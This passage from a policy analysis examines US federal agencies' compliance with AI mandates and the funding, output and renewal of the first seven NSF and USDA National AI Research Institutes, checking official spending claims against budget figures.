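Kratsios and Parker wrote that the administration had "led the development of the first international statement on AI Principles", meaning the principles the OECD adopted in May 2019. The Federal Laboratory Consortium reprinted a White House announcement that makes the same claim, but the reprint is not independent support.

Many governments endorsed the principles, and OSTP reported that the G7 and G20 had adopted similar ones, which shows that American officials backed a text other governments could accept. It does not show who proposed the principles, who wrote them or whose objections shaped the final wording. The claim of leadership may be true, since the United States is the OECD's largest member and home to most of the leading AI companies, but it depends on the administration's own account. OSTP's executive summary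 describes the principles more precisely than the letter does, as the first international "consensus agreements" on trustworthy AI. That wording allows for earlier statements that governments had not negotiated.

### Did agencies do better with later instructions?

Agencies followed a similar instruction much more closely in 2024. Under an order by Biden and a new OMB memorandum, they had to publish plans for managing their own use of AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 86% of large agencies had published a plan or a written statement about their AI use by October 2024, compared with 12% for the Agency AI Plans.

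The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the earlier group included many small commissions. Among all 266 agencies that Wang and colleagues examined, only 55, about a fifth, had published anything. But cabinet departments, which allow a fairer comparison, also improved. All 15 published plans in 2024, most of them on time, while only three had published the earlier plans a year and a half after the deadline.

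Lawrence and colleagues had blamed the earlier failures mainly on a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The later results suggest that leadership and clarity mattered more than staff. In 2024 every agency had to name a chief AI officer, and the White House tracked progress on a central website. Yet 89% of the chief AI officers agencies publicly identified already had another senior job, and about two-thirds of agencies did not ask Congress for money specifically for AI. Publicity seems to have helped too. After the 2022 white paper, at least eight agencies posted the lists of AI uses that the December 2020 order required, or explained why they had none.

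The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar change. According to Wang and colleagues, it reported in 2023 that agencies had not met key requirements of the AI in Government Act, including guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. It later checked 13 requirements of Biden's order that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The White House had said it missed no deadlines under that order, and the auditors confirmed this for those 13 requirements. None of these requirements came from the 2019 order, and the 13 unknowns in the Stanford count remain unresolved.

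In January 2025, Wang and colleagues still described the 2019 order as the start of the recent body of law on federal AI use. Whatever its formal status now, all its deadlines have passed and only continuing duties remain, such as the yearly count of AI research spending, which the government was still publishing in 2026.

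## The first seven AI research institutes and what became of them

The National AI Research Institutes are easier to track than most of the instructions in the 2019 order, because each has a budget, a director and an end date. NSF and USDA-NIFA, the Agriculture Department's research funding agency, announced the first seven in August 2020. Four have since won a second five-year award, and one has lost its funding. There is no public sign that the other two, which work on food and farming, have been renewed.

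### Where the program came from

Academic computer scientists asked for national AI centers before NSF had created any. In 2018 and 2019, the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computing researchers agree on long-term goals, brought together more than 100 people to write a 20-year roadmap for AI research. They published it in August 2019 and recommended, among other things, a set of centers where several universities would work together on an important area of AI. *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (Wright, 2020), a post on the consortium's blog, linked the new institutes to that recommendation.

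Others trace the program to the government. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, in *NSF and NIFA awards CDA $20M to develop new AIFARMS Institute* (2020), credited the 2019 update of the federal AI research plan. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the institutes followed the 2019 order. All of these probably played a part. OSTP mentioned the program in the year-one report only six months after the roadmap came out, so NSF had probably started planning it earlier. But researchers began the roadmap before Trump signed the order, so the idea did not come from the White House alone.

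In its first call for proposals, NSF offered planning grants in any suitable area of AI research and larger awards for full institutes. Each institute had to focus on at least one of six themes: trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, agriculture and food, education, making molecules, and physics. NSF and its partners picked one institute for each theme except agriculture, where USDA-NIFA paid for two.

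| Lead university | Subject | Funder | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal hazards | NSF | Not renewed |
| Texas at Austin | Theory and algorithms of machine learning | NSF | Renewed in 2025 |
| Colorado Boulder | AI that helps students learn in groups | NSF | Renewed in 2025 |
| Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Designing and making molecules (the Molecule Maker Lab) | NSF | Renewed in 2025 |
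| MIT | AI and fundamental physics | NSF | Renewed in 2026 |
| California, Davis | Food systems, from crop breeding to nutrition | USDA-NIFA | No sign of renewal |
| Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Farming, including robots, livestock and soil | USDA-NIFA | No sign of renewal |

Each institute was due to receive about $20 million over five years to fund work at several universities. Only the Texas team works mainly on machine learning itself. The other six each apply AI to a particular field, although the MIT team also uses ideas from physics to improve AI.

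The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Highway Administration were also partners in the program, but the council's tables show no money from either for the first seven institutes. Homeland Security's first contributions, $1.4 million in fiscal 2021, went to three institutes in the next round. As of December 2021, the Transportation Department had committed money but had not assigned it to an institute.

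### What "trustworthy" meant in Oklahoma

The Oklahoma institute brought together AI researchers, atmospheric and ocean scientists, and risk communication specialists to build AI for predicting dangerous weather and coastal hazards. NSF described the goal as "user-driven trustworthy AI."

Alan Gerard is a meteorologist who spent about 35 years at NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency. In FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, he said the team worked to ensure that forecasters and other users would understand and trust AI forecasts. Being right on average isn't enough for that, because a forecaster deciding whether to warn a town about a tornado also needs some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong.

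This is a much narrower goal than making AI trustworthy in general. In the year-one report, OSTP cited NSF's trustworthy AI theme when it discussed unsolved safety problems, but the only institute NSF funded under that theme in 2020 worked on weather. Some of its methods might help in medicine or other fields where experts rely on AI predictions, but there was no good reason to expect the institute to solve the problems OSTP described.

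### How $140 million became "over $1 billion"

On August 26, 2020, officials announced the seven AI institutes together with five quantum research centers at Energy Department laboratories. They advertised "over $1 billion in awards." The official release, the Department of Energy's *White House Office of Technology Policy, National Science Foundation and Department of Energy* (2020), breaks the money down:

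- $140 million for the AI institutes
- $625 million for the quantum centers, subject to appropriations by Congress
- $340 million in contributions to the quantum centers from companies and universities

The total is $1,105 million, and AI accounts for about 13% of it. The federal share is $765 million, so officials reached a billion only by counting non-federal contributions as awards. Some of those contributions were in kind. VentureBeat reported that IBM would provide time on its quantum computers and that Microsoft would provide staff and materials.

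The officials also gave slightly different figures. The White House's *The Trump Administration Is Investing $1 Billion in Research Institutes*, published the same day, puts the outside contributions at $300 million and the quantum funding at "up to" $625 million. VentureBeat took the $300 million to be part of the $625 million, which would reduce the announced total to $765 million, but the White House described the $300 million as additional.

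About seven-eighths of the money was for quantum research, which readers could work out from the full release but not from the headline.

Kratsios called the announcement "an unprecedented investment" without giving a comparison. NSF was more specific, calling its own five institutes the "most significant federal investment in AI research and workforce development to date." USDA-NIFA (2020) used the same words for all seven institutes.

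The claim is hard to defend if "significant" means large. The seven institutes received $33.6 million in fiscal 2020, about 2% of what civilian agencies reported spending on AI research that year. An Air Force AI accelerator at MIT was better funded than any of them, at $15.5 million a year, almost four times what NSF gave MIT's physics institute.

NSF has a better case if it was referring to how the institutes work. Amy McGovern, who directs the Oklahoma institute, told FedScoop that large grants bring people from different universities together in a way that small awards to one or two researchers can't. The institutes also combined research with training on a scale that an ordinary grant doesn't allow.

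VentureBeat compared the announcement unfavorably with plans abroad. The European Commission had promised to raise its AI investment to €1.5 billion by the end of 2020, France had a €1.5 billion initiative, and South Korea planned to spend about $1.95 billion over several years. But these were broad programs, so the fairer comparison is with all federal AI research, which came to about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2020, excluding defense. The $1 billion headline figure that VentureBeat used for the United States, however, greatly overstated the new money for AI.

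Its point about immigration was stronger. In June 2020, the administration had barred workers on several kinds of visa from entering the country until the end of the year. The ban covered H-1B visas for skilled workers, and an estimated 35% of H-1B holders have an AI-related degree. Trump had also considered suspending a program that lets foreign students work in the United States for up to three years after graduating. Officials were promoting the institutes partly to build an AI workforce, and the visa limits worked against that. The limits mattered less for institutes that trained mostly Americans, as one of the Oklahoma institute's partner campuses did.

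### Did the total pass $300 million by summer 2021?

Officials also correctly expected total awards to exceed $300 million by the following summer. In July 2021, NSF announced 11 more institutes for a combined $220 million. Bates (2021) confirmed in *Expanding the geography of innovation* that the first round came to $140 million, so the two rounds totaled $360 million. The awards were five-year commitments, and federal budgets for the institutes in fiscal 2020 and 2021 came to only $108 million.

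The White House had said the total would include money from partner agencies but had not mentioned companies. NSF brought in corporate sponsors for the second round. Amazon and Google helped fund one institute, Intel two and Accenture one, but NSF did not say in its announcement how much each company gave.

The four institutes cost about $80 million in total and companies paid only part of that, so at least $280 million of the $360 million was public money. It seems likely that companies paid less than $60 million, which would put the public total above $300 million. The federal budgets for these four institutes came to $30.9 million for fiscal 2021 and 2022 combined, close to the $32 million expected if the government were paying for everything. The company share was probably small, unless NSF's figures include corporate money that it passed on or the companies paid most of their share later.

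### The 2020 law and yearly spending

After NSF announced the first institutes, Congress gave the program a legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which made NSF the lead agency. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), institutes must involve public and private partners, work across several universities and fields, and train an AI workforce. They must also address the ethical, safety and security implications of AI research. Agencies must report on the institutes and their budgets every year.

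| Fiscal year | Federal money for the institutes (millions) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33.6 | Actual |
| 2021 | 74.4 | Enacted |
| 2022 | 77.9 | Actual |
| 2023 | 118.5 | Actual |
| 2024 | 69.0 | Enacted |
| 2025 | 72.3 | Requested |

In 2023, NSF announced seven more institutes at a cost of $140 million, bringing the total to 25. Even that year, the program accounted for less than 4% of federal AI research spending.

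The steep drop in funding in 2024 is largely due to the timing of payments. NITRD figures show that USDA-NIFA's contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million, about two-thirds of the total drop. USDA-NIFA sometimes pays two years of funding at once. For example, it gave an institute at the University of Minnesota $8 million in 2023 and planned to give it nothing in 2024 and $4 million in 2025. NSF's payments are also uneven. The Molecule Maker Lab received $7.5 million in fiscal 2020, and its budget for the next year was $0.5 million.

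### What the first seven produced

Most of the available numbers come from the institutes or from NSF, and they measure activity better than results.

The MIT-led physics institute, IAIFI, reports more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 software packages. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article from a company that sells grant-writing software, adds that the institute's doctoral program has awarded 20 degrees since 2021. Three of the eight postdoctoral fellows it trained have become professors.

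The Colorado institute built two AI partners for classrooms, CoBi and JIA (Buntz, 2025, *NSF invests $100 million in new U.S. AI research institutes*), which help groups of students discuss a problem and reason about it together. In its July 2025 announcement of new awards, NSF said that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from these tools and from new lessons about AI. It gave no test scores or comparison with other classrooms, so the number shows only how many people the institute reached, not how much they learned.

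NSF made its largest claim about the Texas institute, whose work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, it called a key technology behind major Google products. It also said the work powers Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. If so, this is the widest practical use of anything the seven institutes have produced. But NSF did not say which methods the companies had adopted, and neither of the models it named is made by Google. Many university and company researchers worked on diffusion models in these years, so it's hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

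NSF said the Molecule Maker Lab had been developing AI to "dramatically speed up" the discovery of molecules, but it did not say how much faster the work had become.

The best figures for the Oklahoma institute cover only one partner, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi. Philippe Tissot, who helped lead the institute from there, told FedScoop that it had supported about 50 students on his campus. The students had given more than 100 presentations as first authors and won 14 awards. Almost all of them were American, and ten had come from a community college. That is a good return on a share of one grant for a campus outside the top tier of research universities.

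The results of the food and farming institutes are harder to find. Yates (2020) reported plans for an autonomous farm in Illinois and new training in agriculture and technology, but NSF did not cover either institute's research in its 2025 account. According to UC Davis, staff at the Davis institute ran the organization that connects the program's institutes with each other and with possible partners. NSF gave no count of companies that researchers at any of the institutes had started.

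The institutes have received little outside evaluation. The annual report that Congress required could have helped, but in 2024 the National Science and Technology Council was still describing what the MIT institute "will" do, four years after it opened. For an institute on adult education, the council reused NSF's 2021 launch announcement almost word for word.

The renewal decisions are probably the best independent evidence. According to Granted, NSF treats renewal as a competition, sends applications to outside experts and may show them the institute's yearly evaluations. A second award therefore suggests specialists thought the work was good. It does not show whether NSF would have got more by spending the same money on ordinary grants.

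### Renewals and the program in late 2026

In July 2025, NSF, Capital One and Intel announced $100 million for institutes. NSF renewed the Texas and Colorado institutes and the Molecule Maker Lab, and funded new institutes on materials at Cornell and on AI assistants at Brown. It also paid for the Davis team to turn its network into a permanent hub. The Molecule Maker Lab's new award is $15 million over five years (Touchstone, 2025, *NSF reinvests in Molecule Maker Lab Institute*), a quarter less than its first.

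The MIT institute was not on that list, but NSF renewed it for five years in 2026. Granted reports that the new award is about $24.9 million, which would make it larger than the first. That figure may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly counts a 2021 institute among the original seven.

NSF turned down the Oklahoma institute in 2025. McGovern said the decision "destroys" the institute and that seven universities would stop working together. The institute had one more year to spend what remained of its original grant. Gerard thought NOAA would struggle to build anything similar on its own and might depend more on private companies.

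NSF did not explain the decision. It told FedScoop that several early institutes were reaching the end of their planned awards and that further awards remained possible. The administration was cutting NSF grants at the time and had proposed closing NOAA's research office, so politics may have counted against an institute that worked on climate. Reviewers may also have preferred other applications. In the same week as FedScoop's report, Kratsios, who had helped to announce the institute five years earlier, told senators that AI would be "an accelerant" for American weather forecasting.

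The status of the two USDA-NIFA institutes is less certain. The website of the Davis institute, AIFS, lists its 2020 award from USDA-NIFA and several NSF grants for running the network, but no second institute award. The website of the Illinois farming institute, AIFARMS, was still online in June 2026 and named both agencies as supporters, but it didn't mention a renewal.

NSF has also started renewing institutes from the 2021 round. Granted reported a $20 million award for an optimization institute led by Georgia Tech. In October 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission* (Johnson, 2026) announced that the adult education institute had funding until 2031. The institute says its tools have reached more than 50,000 learners in over 500 courses, and it hopes to reach up to 370,000 by the end of its second award.

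NSF AIVO, the Davis hub, counted 29 institutes after the 2025 awards. In September 2026, Trump signed an order directing agencies to use the term "super intelligence," so NSF renamed its AI web page *Super Intelligence*. NSF still lists the National AI Research Institutes there under their old name, and says it invests over $700 million a year in the field, up from the $500 million it cited in 2020.

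NSF is putting some of its new money elsewhere, including into a $100 million program announced in 2026 to give researchers in different states better access to computing and data. NSF's last call for new institutes, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, covered awards for fiscal 2024 and 2025. According to Granted, NSF had no open call in September 2026, so new teams could not apply, though existing institutes could compete for a second award.
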